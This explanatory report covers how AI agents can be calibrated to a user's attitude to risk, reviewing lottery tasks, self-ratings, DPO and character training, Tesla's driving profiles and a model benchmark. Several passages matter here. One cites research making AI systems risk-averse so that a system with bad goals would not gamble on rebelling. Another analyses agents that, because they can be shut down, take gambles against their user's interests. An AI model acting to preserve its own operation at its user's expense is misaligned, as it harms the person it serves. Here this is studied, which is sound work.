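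Other economists objected that participants had always faced the large real prizes after the other lists, so experience with those lists might have affected their choices. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, Holt and Laury (2005) therefore gave some new participants only one list each. Raising the stakes twentyfold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with hypothetical money.

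These results count against constant relative risk aversion, under which the number of safe choices should not depend on the stakes. The user with six safe choices might well make seven if the prizes were twenty times larger. Her r would then be between 0.68 and 0.97, and her certainty equivalent for the toss between $100 and $10 would fall to between $32 and $39. A developer could make every agent somewhat more cautious than its user's answers imply, but this would make many agents too cautious, because almost half of the 93 people didn't change their choices. Experiments with other tasks have had mixed results on whether real money matters, so the right correction may also differ between methods.

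### How far the methods agree

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results for the same person, and valid if those results reflect her attitude to risk rather than, for instance, her skill at arithmetic. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest body of evidence on reliability. It combines data on 358 measures and 579,114 people from surveys that questioned the same people more than once. It estimates reliability as the share of the differences between people that is not random error. This share was 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks and 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, such as smoking, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, including lottery choices.

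*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* gives 0.8 as a benchmark for the correlation between people's results on two occasions. Self-ratings fall well below it. If the German question has a reliability of 0.61, someone who answers 7 today would answer about 6 on average if asked again, and her second answer could easily be 4 or 8.

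Combining many measures can solve this problem. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin and extracted a general factor, a score for what the measures have in common (*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*). *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that the factor had a reliability of 0.85 when 109 participants returned six months later. But the original tests took a whole day, longer than most users would spend setting up an agent.

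The methods also differ in whom they classify as cautious. In the data of Frey and colleagues, questionnaires and behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06, and the tasks correlated with each other at just 0.08. Frey's team also ranked the participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If every measure gave the same ranking, these averages would range from near 1 to near 1,507, whereas random rankings would put almost everyone near the middle. The averages for the questionnaires fell between these extremes, but those for the behavioural tasks were almost the same as random rankings would produce. One task could therefore rank Kate as more cautious than Nate, and another could rank her as less cautious.

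Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues also found correlations of about 0.1 or less between different types of measure, and the measures' reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Each method seems to pick up something besides an attitude to risk. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that behavioural tasks differ widely in how their results relate to numeracy and working memory, and traced these differences to how the tasks present the choices. Holt and Laury note that when a method uses prices, people tend to ask a high price for a lottery they own, which makes them look risk-seeking, but offer a low price for one they don't own, which makes them look risk-averse.

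These statistics may make lottery tasks look worse for calibration than they are, because they compare people with one another. With small real stakes, three-quarters of Holt and Laury's participants made four, five or six safe choices, so a one-row error would change many of their rankings. But if the user with six safe choices had made five, her certainty equivalent for the toss between $100 and $10 would have been $46 to $52 instead of $39 to $46. Few of Holt and Laury's participants changed by more than one row when they repeated the small-stakes list later in the session. A price list may therefore be accurate enough for an agent that makes small purchases, even if it is too noisy to show which of two users is more cautious. An error of the same proportion would matter much more if the user's life savings were at stake.

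### Different attitudes in different parts of life

Someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may be very careful with her pension. Dohmen and colleagues also asked people how willing they were to take risks in driving, financial matters, sport and leisure, health, and career. The correlations between these answers were mostly near 0.5, and a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation in the five answers and the general rating. Dohmen and colleagues take this as evidence of a common trait, though people may give similar answers partly because the questions share a format. Even if the format had no effect, a correlation of 0.5 means that an answer about one domain explains only a quarter of the variation in answers about another. An agent that has learned a user's attitude to risk from her travel bookings therefore has little basis for deciding how much risk to take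 with her savings.

Specific questions also predict behaviour better in their own domains. People whose rating for financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 34% more likely to live in a household that owned shares, and people whose career rating was one standard deviation higher were 43% more likely to be self-employed. The general rating predicted share ownership, self-employment, smoking and taking part in sport, but less strongly than the matching specific question did. The €100,000 investment question predicted owning shares but not self-employment or smoking.

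More recent evidence is less favourable to the general rating. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various risks. Their general attitude to risk predicted how often they did so on its own, but not once the analysis included other traits, such as impulsivity and sensation seeking. Attitudes to health and social risks remained useful predictors. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, which is a problem for agents that learn from behaviour. A user who buys things on impulse may not want an agent that does the same, even though her purchases reveal that preference.

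A low rating can also reflect a belief about danger. Dohmen and colleagues point out that people may report less willingness to take risks in driving than in sport because they think driving is more dangerous. Suppose a woman gives herself 2 out of 10 for financial risks because she believes the stock market crashes every few years. An agent that combined this rating with its own estimate of the chance of a crash would count the danger twice and invest more cautiously than she would if she knew the odds.

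### Rough ratings or detailed choices

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that developers should prefer general self-ratings to hypothetical lottery choices. They also predict that sorting users into a few broad classes may work better than learning only from individual data. A later meta-analysis by Bagaïni's team supports their claim that self-ratings are more reliable than behavioural tasks (0.61 against 0.25). The German results also support using general self-ratings for agents that work in many domains, because the general rating predicted a wider range of behaviour than the investment question did.

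But a reliable measure is useful only if it is relevant to the decisions the agent has to make. A user's height is a more reliable measure than any of these, and taller people are slightly more willing to take risks, but height would be a poor basis for calibrating an agent. The case against lotteries is also weaker for agents that handle money, because the investment question did predict who owned shares.

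The comparison also depends on how much data the developer can collect. Under a standard formula for how lengthening a test affects its reliability, about five independent repetitions of a task with a reliability of 0.25 would give a combined reliability of about 0.61. Few people would sit through five price lists, but an agent in daily use could occasionally present a realistic choice as part of its work. This calculation does not show whether an AI system can learn enough from such choices. Repetition would reduce random error but would not correct a task that measures the wrong thing.

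An agent also needs a way to turn a rating into decisions, because it can't tell from an answer of 5 out of 10 whether to accept $35 in place of the toss between $100 and $10. Dohmen and colleagues worked out a conversion in which, for someone with no wealth, an answer of 0 corresponds to a coefficient of risk aversion of about 2.9, and each additional point lowers it by 0.381. The most common answer, 5, then gives a coefficient of about 1 and a certainty equivalent of about $32 for the toss, so the agent should accept the $35. However, they based the conversion on answers to the hypothetical €100,000 question, so an agent that used it would still be relying on a hypothetical lottery.

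Rough ratings are therefore easiest to justify as a starting point. For developers who still want to use choices between gambles, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend coarse questions that resemble real decisions in the agent's own domain. VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* similarly advises researchers to use a method as close as possible to the decision they are studying, and ideally to check it against a second method. An investing agent could ask a user to rate her willingness to take financial risks, then offer her a few choices between portfolios with her actual savings at stake, and ask again if her rating and choices disagreed. It would also have to repeat these questions over the years. In large Dutch and German surveys, Dohmen, Falk, Golsteyn and colleagues found that people's willingness to take risks declines steadily until about age 65, so an agent calibrated to a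 user at thirty would probably be too bold for her at sixty.

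## Making an agent act on a user's attitude to risk

Calibration requires measuring a user's attitude to risk and then making the agent act on it. A language model has no single risk coefficient that a developer could set to Kate's value. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and on the text it receives before it answers. A developer can change either to make it more or less cautious. The agent can imitate the user's choices, follow her written instructions, or learn from her ratings of what it does.

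### Imitation, instructions and ratings

For imitation, the developer collects situations like those the agent will face and records the user's choice in each. The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make those choices more probable. Each example adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the user's choice, and training reduces the average penalty. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to Kate's safe restaurant, the penalty is 0.51, and at 90% it is 0.11. A developer with only a few examples can skip training and put the examples in the prompt, from which the model infers the pattern.

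A model trained to imitate a user's choices also copies the user's slips and impulse purchases. It may learn the form of the examples without the attitude to risk behind them, and then behave differently when a decision is presented in another form.

With written instructions, the user describes her attitude in words, and the model interprets them each time it makes a decision. The developer doesn't fit anything. This method is the easiest to revise, since she only has to change a sentence. It fails if she can't describe her attitude, or if her description doesn't specify how much risk is too much. For example, an agent told to "be careful with my money" can't tell from that instruction whether to accept $35 in place of a coin toss between $100 and $10.

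To learn from ratings, the agent needs the user to score or compare its actions or proposals. The developer can fit a second model that predicts her ratings, and then train the agent to earn high predicted ratings. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the second model. It uses pairs of responses in which the user preferred one to the other, and minimises this quantity:

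loss = −ln σ( β·[ ln(p(better)/p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse)/p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives a response, and p₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable than it was originally and the rejected one less probable.

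Ratings can fail to reflect a user's attitude to risk if the user gives them after learning the outcome. Suppose Kate rates each evening once it is over, giving 10 for dinner at the popular restaurant, 4 for the mediocre one and 0 for no dinner. Over many evenings, trying the popular restaurant earns an average of 5, and booking the mediocre one earns 4. An agent trained to earn the highest average rating would try the popular restaurant every time, which is what Nate would want, even though Kate rated every evening honestly. Her caution is about the gamble as a whole, so to convey it she would have to rate the decision before learning how it turned out.

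### Showing or telling

The experiment by Ellis and Huang, described earlier, compared imitation with written instructions. In the first round, participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, because one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, five were hard, mostly because the averages were close, and six tested for patterns like the one Allais described. Participants then had at least a minute to write a prompt, with their earlier choices on the screen. Ellis and Huang analysed data from 267 of the 296 American adults who completed the experiment, excluding 6 whose prompts contained no information about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

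Participants made their second round of choices without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' predictions. They had reason to write a useful prompt, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had chosen for them. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without any retraining.

| Information used for the prediction | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
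| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| An economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The economic model used the standard formula for constant relative risk aversion, with an allowance for random errors. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent given the same 13 choices, so a leading language model learned about as much from those choices as the economic model did.

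Two choices were enough to match the participant's own prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the Allais-type pairs. Two choices from the easy pairs weren't enough, presumably because most people choose the same way on those. A developer who can take only a little of the user's time should therefore ask about gambles on which people disagree.

The participants' prompts did worse largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. The words "expected" and "value" appeared seven times more often in Claude's prompts, while "highest" and "chance" appeared five times more often in the participants'. A written description can be about as informative as the choices themselves, but few people can produce one unaided. The results also depended on which model wrote the prompts. When Ellis and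 Huang repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote did no better than the participants' (71%), but it reached 74% when it used Claude's.

Results also varied between participants. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the rest were ties. Each additional Allais-type pattern that a participant showed lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Written instructions may therefore work worst for people like Kate, whose attitude to risk doesn't fit expected utility theory.

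### How much control this gives

An agent that knew nothing about a participant matched about 8.5 of her 13 later decisions. Giving the agent her prompt raised this to about 9.2, and giving it her 13 test choices raised it to about 9.6. The choices eliminated about a quarter of the uninformed agent's errors.

This probably understates her control. People don't always repeat their own choices, so even a perfect proxy agent would fall short of 100%. Many mismatches were on hard pairs with similar averages, where the wrong lottery may have made little difference to the participant. The gain is also a net figure. If her data improved 12% of the agent's decisions and worsened 3%, the match would rise by only nine points, although she had changed 15% of the decisions.

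But the two easy pairs make both agents look better than they were. The agent with the choices matched 99% of the decisions on those pairs. On the other 11, it matched only about 70% and the agent with the prompt about 66%, while tossing a coin would match half. An agent this accurate might be acceptable for many small purchases, but a user would have little reason to trust it with one large, irreversible decision.

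Participants were also poor at picking the better agent. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about the agents. On average, those who picked the agent with their prompt believed it predicted them better, but it did worse.

A user's words and choices can also conflict. In about a quarter of decisions, the two agents predicted different lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave another agent both kinds of information to see which it would follow. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest that Anthropic's training method gives more priority to what users say they want. If a user who has always played safe writes an instruction to be bolder, one product might follow it in two-thirds of the conflicts with her past choices and another in only half, and she would have to test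 them to find out.

### What training adds

Changing a model's weights can produce a much closer match, at least when the developer knows the target exactly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) replaced human users with six formulas called utility functions, including risk-averse and risk-seeking ones. They used each function to generate choices between lotteries, with some randomness, and then tried to make six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, choose in the same way.

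Giving the models up to 40 examples to read didn't make them match the targets' choices any better. With supervised fine-tuning, they matched between 58% and 97% of choices on new lotteries, depending on the model and the target. With DPO, they matched between 85% and 98%. DPO was more accurate in 32 of the 36 combinations. Because the targets chose partly at random, even the correct formula would have matched between 94% and nearly 100% of their choices.

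The failure of examples seems to contradict Ellis and Huang's result, in which an agent gained nine points from reading 13 choices. The most likely explanation is that their agent ran on a much more capable model, which reasoned about each pair before answering. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models trained to reason tend to choose rationally and, unlike conversational models, are not affected by the order or framing of gambles. Results from small conversational models are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can learn from examples.

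Fine-tuning can also set an attitude to risk precisely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to value each option at its average payoff minus a coefficient times its risk. The target coefficient was 0.0045, and the model's choices from new menus implied a coefficient of 0.00456, about 1% too high. A real user's answers to a price list give only a wide range for her coefficient. So for simple gambles, the main obstacle to matching a user's attitude closely is finding out what it is.

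Training can also make an agent follow a guess about the user more faithfully. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked two small models to classify the attitudes to risk of 400 invented personas, half men and half women. Llama 3 called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. It also invested less for the women, an average of $5.11 out of $10 against $6.33 for the men. But when the researchers worked out certainty equivalents from the models' choices in more complicated gambles, they found no significant differences by sex or age, so the models weren't applying their stereotypes about who was cautious.

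The researchers set out to fix this inconsistency. For each persona, they paired a statement that fitted the label a model had given it with one that didn't, and used DPO to make the fitting statement more probable. They report that this brought the models' answers closer to the personas' supposed attitudes, especially in complex tasks. But the training data didn't include any human's attitude to risk, and the labels greatly exaggerate real differences. If a quarter of men counted as risk-averse, the gap between men's and women's ratings in the German survey would make about a third of women risk-averse, rather than 94.5%. If a woman's agent relied on such labels, it would probably be calibrated to a stereotype.

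A developer with millions of users would also prefer not to train a separate model for each. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model with a continuous setting for risk aversion that users can change without retraining. Their measure of risk, conditional value-at-risk, is the average result in the worst share of cases. The setting controls how strongly the model avoids rare but severely harmful responses, so they haven't shown that it would work for gambles with a user's money. But their work suggests that one model can offer users a range of attitudes to risk.

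### Instructions that change too much

Written instructions can greatly change the attitude to risk a model expresses, though not always by the right amount. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answer Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times under each of several prompts. The models' average risk scores were between 9 and 11 when they were told to answer as a risk-averse individual, between 18 and 22 as a risk-neutral one, and between 34 and 39 as a risk-seeking one. Wang and colleagues found that cautious and aggressive prompts shifted models' answers to a different questionnaire in the intended direction, but concluded that prompts can't set an attitude to risk precisely.

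Other details in a prompt can matter as much as the instruction about risk. When Cho and colleagues described the investor only as having no investing experience, the three models' average scores were between 5 and 10, lower in each model than when the prompt said "risk-averse". Part of the drop is automatic, because the questionnaire asks about investment knowledge and past investments. Even so, a user who mentions that she is new to investing could get a more cautious agent than a user who asks for caution.

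The instruction about risk also changed the models' scores for investment time horizon. Gemini's score fell from 18 to 10 when it answered as a risk-seeking individual, while GPT-4o's was higher for a risk-seeking individual (17.8) than for a risk-averse one (12.3). A young saver who asked for bolder long-term investments might therefore get a short-term strategy from Gemini but not from GPT-4o.

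The model's existing attitude to risk can also limit the effect of a user's instruction. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) profiles these default attitudes across tasks and domains. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. They also report that this caution persists when prompts are written to counter it. A bold user's instruction might therefore make her agent bolder but still more cautious than she is.

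An instruction about risk can also change decisions that it shouldn't affect, as an auction experiment illustrates. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid against one another in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each model was told how much the item was worth to it, and its best strategy was to bid exactly that amount.

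Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $25, she wins with a bid of $30 and pays $25, and bidding $26 would not lower the price. If the highest rival bid is $28, a bid of $26 loses an item she could have had for $2 less than it was worth to her. If the highest rival bid is $35, she can win only by paying $5 more than it is worth to her. Whatever her rivals do, she cannot do better than to bid $30. Cautious and bold bidders should therefore both bid $30, and telling a bidder to be risk-averse should not change her bid.

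Without any instruction about risk, the models' bids differed from the true value by an average of $3.20. With a risk-averse persona, the average error rose to $4.71, and the share of the models' written plans that mentioned risk rose from 29% to 99%. The persona therefore changed decisions that an attitude to risk should not affect. An agent that bid too low because of such an instruction would lose items its user wanted without protecting her from anything. Developers testing calibration should therefore include some decisions that ought to stay the same whatever the setting.

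A risk-seeking persona had a different effect. It raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6% to 66%, but the average error changed only from $3.20 to $3.49, which was not statistically significant. The persona should not have affected the bids, so this is close to the right result. But a user who read the plans would have thought her instruction had made the agent bid more boldly.

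The evidence for overreach is tentative. Zhu and colleagues treated the personas as an exploratory comparison, and the effect of the risk-averse persona was not significant in a stricter check. They also chose older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they made enough mistakes to study. More capable models bid close to the true value, and they may be less likely to apply an attitude to risk where it is irrelevant.

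### From lotteries to other decisions

An agent calibrated with lotteries may have to book flights or help its user decide whether to change jobs. Wang and colleagues gave some of their DPO-trained models a questionnaire about risks in five areas of life. The models' answers differed most on financial risks and much less on ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The model trained to be risk-seeking gave the boldest answers on financial risks. Training on financial lotteries seems to have changed mainly the models' attitude to financial risk.

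*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) examines whether a model's answers to simple questions predict its advice on realistic problems. The researchers tested 54 models with no special training about risk and analysed the 29 whose answers were competent and consistent enough. The models answered surveys, chose between lotteries and advised people on 508 personal dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Models with bolder survey answers gave bolder advice, but their lottery choices did not predict their advice.

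This experiment compared different models' default attitudes, so it doesn't show how training one model on lotteries would change its advice. But together with the questionnaire results, it gives developers reason to doubt that an agent will apply what it has learned from a user's lottery choices to her other decisions. They would have to test the agent on the kinds of decisions it will make.

Fish and colleagues also checked whether the models adapted their advice to the person asking. They surveyed the 254 people who wrote the dilemmas about their attitudes to risk, and examined 44,196 model responses to the dilemmas. A writer's attitude had no detectable effect on how often a model recommended the riskier option, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The models saw only the dilemmas, not the survey answers, so the result suggests that users can't count on an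 agent to infer their attitude to risk from how they describe a problem.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) also studies whether risk aversion carries over from small stakes to large ones, but for a different purpose. The researchers wanted to make AI systems cautious about acquiring resources for themselves, so that a system with bad goals would rather cooperate with people than risk rebelling. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse on small gambles and found that this carried over only partially to astronomically large ones.

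Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to improve on this by combining a written description with training. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and gave them to a frozen copy of a model. They then trained another copy, which didn't have the descriptions, to respond as the frozen copy would. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none of which offered a choice between two options with numerical probabilities. Describing the character ("I am risk-averse") worked better than listing procedures for it to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

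The results depended heavily on the model and the format. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time when the researchers changed the question format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words. Versions trained on examples of the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. On two of Google's Gemma models, however, the versions trained on examples did at least as well as the character-trained ones. When the researchers removed the menu and let the models divide a budget freely, the versions trained on examples often answered as if they still had a menu and put everything on the gamble. An agent that had passed every test in the original format could therefore make a reckless decision when its user asked a question in a new way.

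On the Gemma models, character training carried over strongly to gambles with computing time but more weakly to gambles with a user's money, which is what a proxy agent handles. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in every test where the gamble was only slightly better than the safe option. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which would be a serious side effect in an agent that manages retirement savings.

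Even a perfect carry-over from small stakes to large ones could be wrong for a user. Dhoot and colleagues trained the models towards *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which a person's current wealth makes no difference to her choices between gambles. Their formula for the utility of x dollars was:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

A coin toss for $100 or nothing then has a certainty equivalent of about $38, which is plausible for a cautious user. But tosses for $10,000 and $1 million both have a certainty equivalent of only $69. This suits the researchers, who want AI systems to care little about enormous gains, but hardly any user would accept $70 in place of an even chance of $1 million. A developer therefore has to find out how a user's attitude changes with the stakes before checking whether the agent follows it.

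### Agents that can run out of money

An agent can have exactly the same attitude to risk as its user and still take different risks from those she would want. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. It uses a version of the bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, and shows that the need to avoid running out can make a rational agent more risk-averse or more risk-seeking. If the resource limit affects the agent and its user differently, the agent can make choices the user doesn't want.

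This can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an agent trades for two weeks, starting with $100, and the software shuts it down if its account is empty. Each week, it can take a sure $10 or accept a coin toss that gains $130 or loses $100, for an average gain of $15. Its user is risk-neutral and would start another agent with a new $100 if this one were shut down. She therefore wants it to accept the toss in both weeks, for an average gain of $30.

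The agent is also risk-neutral, but it counts only the profits it makes before it shuts down. If it accepts the toss in the first week, it has a 50% chance of reaching the second, so its average profit is $15 + 0.5 × $15 = $22.50. If it takes the sure $10 first and accepts the toss in the second week, its average profit is $10 + $15 = $25. It therefore takes the sure $10 in the first week, although its user would want it to accept the toss.

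The same kind of limit can make an agent reckless. Suppose the account has fallen to $20, and the trading platform will close it tonight if it holds less than $50. The agent expects to earn another $300 if the account stays open. It can stake the $20 on a one-in-ten chance of $60. To the agent, this is worth 0.1 × ($60 + $300) = $36, so it gambles. But the user could keep the account open by adding $30 herself. She would get the $300 either way, so for her the agent has exchanged $20 for a gamble worth 0.1 × $60 = $6.

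If a developer tested either agent on single lotteries, it would match its user perfectly, because the difference appears only when a loss can end the agent's work. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose ways to reduce such differences. In these examples, the developer could have the agent account for what the user can still earn after the agent shuts down and for her option of adding money. The developer would also have to test the agent over a series of decisions, under the spending limits and shutdown rules it will have in use.

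## Building a menu of agents and measuring how each takes risks

A developer can offer users a menu of agents instead of calibrating an agent to each user. To build the menu, the developer chooses a range of attitudes to risk, fixes a few profiles within it, tests whether each agent takes risks as intended, and describes the results to users. A profile can also vary with context. In examples from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a financial agent is more cautious with large sums than with small ones, or more cautious than an agent that books restaurants.

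### The investment menu

The Charles Schwab portfolios that Clatterbuck and colleagues use as their example of a menu have these contents and hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Annual return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
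| Annual volatility | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary around their average.

Schwab offers no portfolio made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds, which Clatterbuck and colleagues interpret as a limit on the risk attitudes its experts were willing to endorse. Similarly, they think a developer shouldn't tailor a self-driving car to an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit.

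The developer also has to decide how far apart the options should be. Moving from the conservative to the moderate portfolio adds 1.3 percentage points to the annual return and 18.3 points to the largest loss. Moving from moderate to aggressive adds only 0.6 points of return and another 12.1 points of loss, so the second move adds more loss per point of return.

A rough calculation shows which users each portfolio would suit. Suppose users have constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient r, and returns follow the bell-shaped pattern common in financial models. A portfolio is then worth as much to a user as a sure investment that grows at this annual rate:

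g + (1 − r)·σ²/2

Here g is the portfolio's annual return, continuously compounded, and σ is its volatility. For a user with an r of 2, the rate is about 7.4% for the conservative portfolio, 7.8% for the moderate one and 7.4% for the aggressive one, so she should choose the moderate one. The moderate portfolio is the best choice only for users with an r between about 1.6 and 2.5. Users who are less risk-averse should choose the aggressive portfolio, and those who are more risk-averse should choose the conservative one.

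Under Dohmen and colleagues' conversion of their 0-to-10 ratings, people who rate their willingness to take risks at 4 or more would belong in the aggressive portfolio. The average rating in their German survey was 4.42. These figures depend on a simple formula and on answers to a hypothetical question, and many of those people would probably refuse a portfolio that could lose 44%. Still, a developer can't assume that the middle option on a menu suits most users just because it is labeled "moderate".

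Schwab can make a portfolio riskier by including more shares, but a language model has no equivalent component. A developer can start with models that have different default attitudes to risk, or steer a single model with instructions or training. Either way, the developer needs a target for each profile, such as certainty equivalents of $30, $40 and $50 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The developer then has to measure whether the agents meet these targets, and whether they still do when the stakes, wording and type of decision change.

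### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), already offers a menu of this kind. The driver has to watch the road, so the software is more closely supervised than most AI agents, but it makes many risky decisions on its own. Until October 2025, drivers could set how far above the speed limit the car would go. Version 14 replaced that setting with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*, each profile determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes.

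Schwab gives figures for its portfolios' returns and losses. Tesla's update notes, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, describe the Mad Max driving profile only as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". The profiles also change between software updates, sometimes drastically. Teslarati reports that some owners found Standard too fast, while a car in Mad Max at one point drove 32 miles per hour in a 35 zone.

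A menu can also lack an option that keeps to the specific limit a user cares about. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), the site's editor says his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. He had chosen the Standard profile because he found Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. With the old setting, he would have allowed the car to go 15 km/h over the limit, or about 65 km/h. This is one driver's account, and his video doesn't show which profile was on.

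The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about Mad Max in October 2025 and said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025). Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles with the software, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. That investigation covers the software as a whole, not just its profiles.

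A year later, Tesla was still releasing updates to version 14 and NHTSA was still investigating, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026). The agency was also reviewing a petition over allegations that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis speed in school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

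Tesla doesn't plan to bring back the old setting. In August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called a maximum speed control "an anti pattern" and wrote that the company was working on learning users' "implied preferences". According to 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, a Chinese news report, Elon Musk has said the cars will remember when a driver takes over and gradually adapt to that driver. So Tesla plans to add calibration to its menu.

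### A benchmark of nine models

Names like Standard and Hurry rank the options but don't measure them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a November 2026 paper by a Rethink Priorities team including Clatterbuck, develops a set of measurements for language models. The team tested nine models with their default attitudes to risk: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2.

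In each test, the model chose between a sure payoff and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. One gamble paid 20 tokens, an invented currency, or nothing, and the sure payoff ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers presented each choice 50 times and fitted a curve to the share of answers that favoured the sure payoff. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure payoff at which this curve crosses 50%. A model that gambles when the sure payoff is 9 and takes the sure payoff when it is 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A score of 9.5 therefore indicates risk neutrality, even though the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average.

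To compare gambles over different goods, the researchers also calculated where the certainty equivalent (CE) falls between the gamble's low payoff L and its high payoff H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

A value of 0.5 is risk-neutral, and lower values are risk-averse. A risk premium expressed as a percentage of the average payoff can be misleading when the gambles differ in spread. For a gamble that pays $85 or $115, the premium can't exceed 15% unless someone prefers a sure payment of less than $85 to the gamble. For a gamble that pays $200 or nothing, it can be as high as 100%. A developer who advertises an agent's risk premium therefore also has to describe the gamble used to measure it.

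### Rewording the question

A risk profile is of little use if the agent's caution depends on how its user phrases a request. The researchers tested for this in Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6. They used 37 versions of the token gamble that differed only in presentation, including one in legal language and one in the style of a drill sergeant. Another 31 versions added remarks that shouldn't matter, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that the user's poker group would see the answer. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the format of the answer and whether the model saw all the sure payoffs at once.

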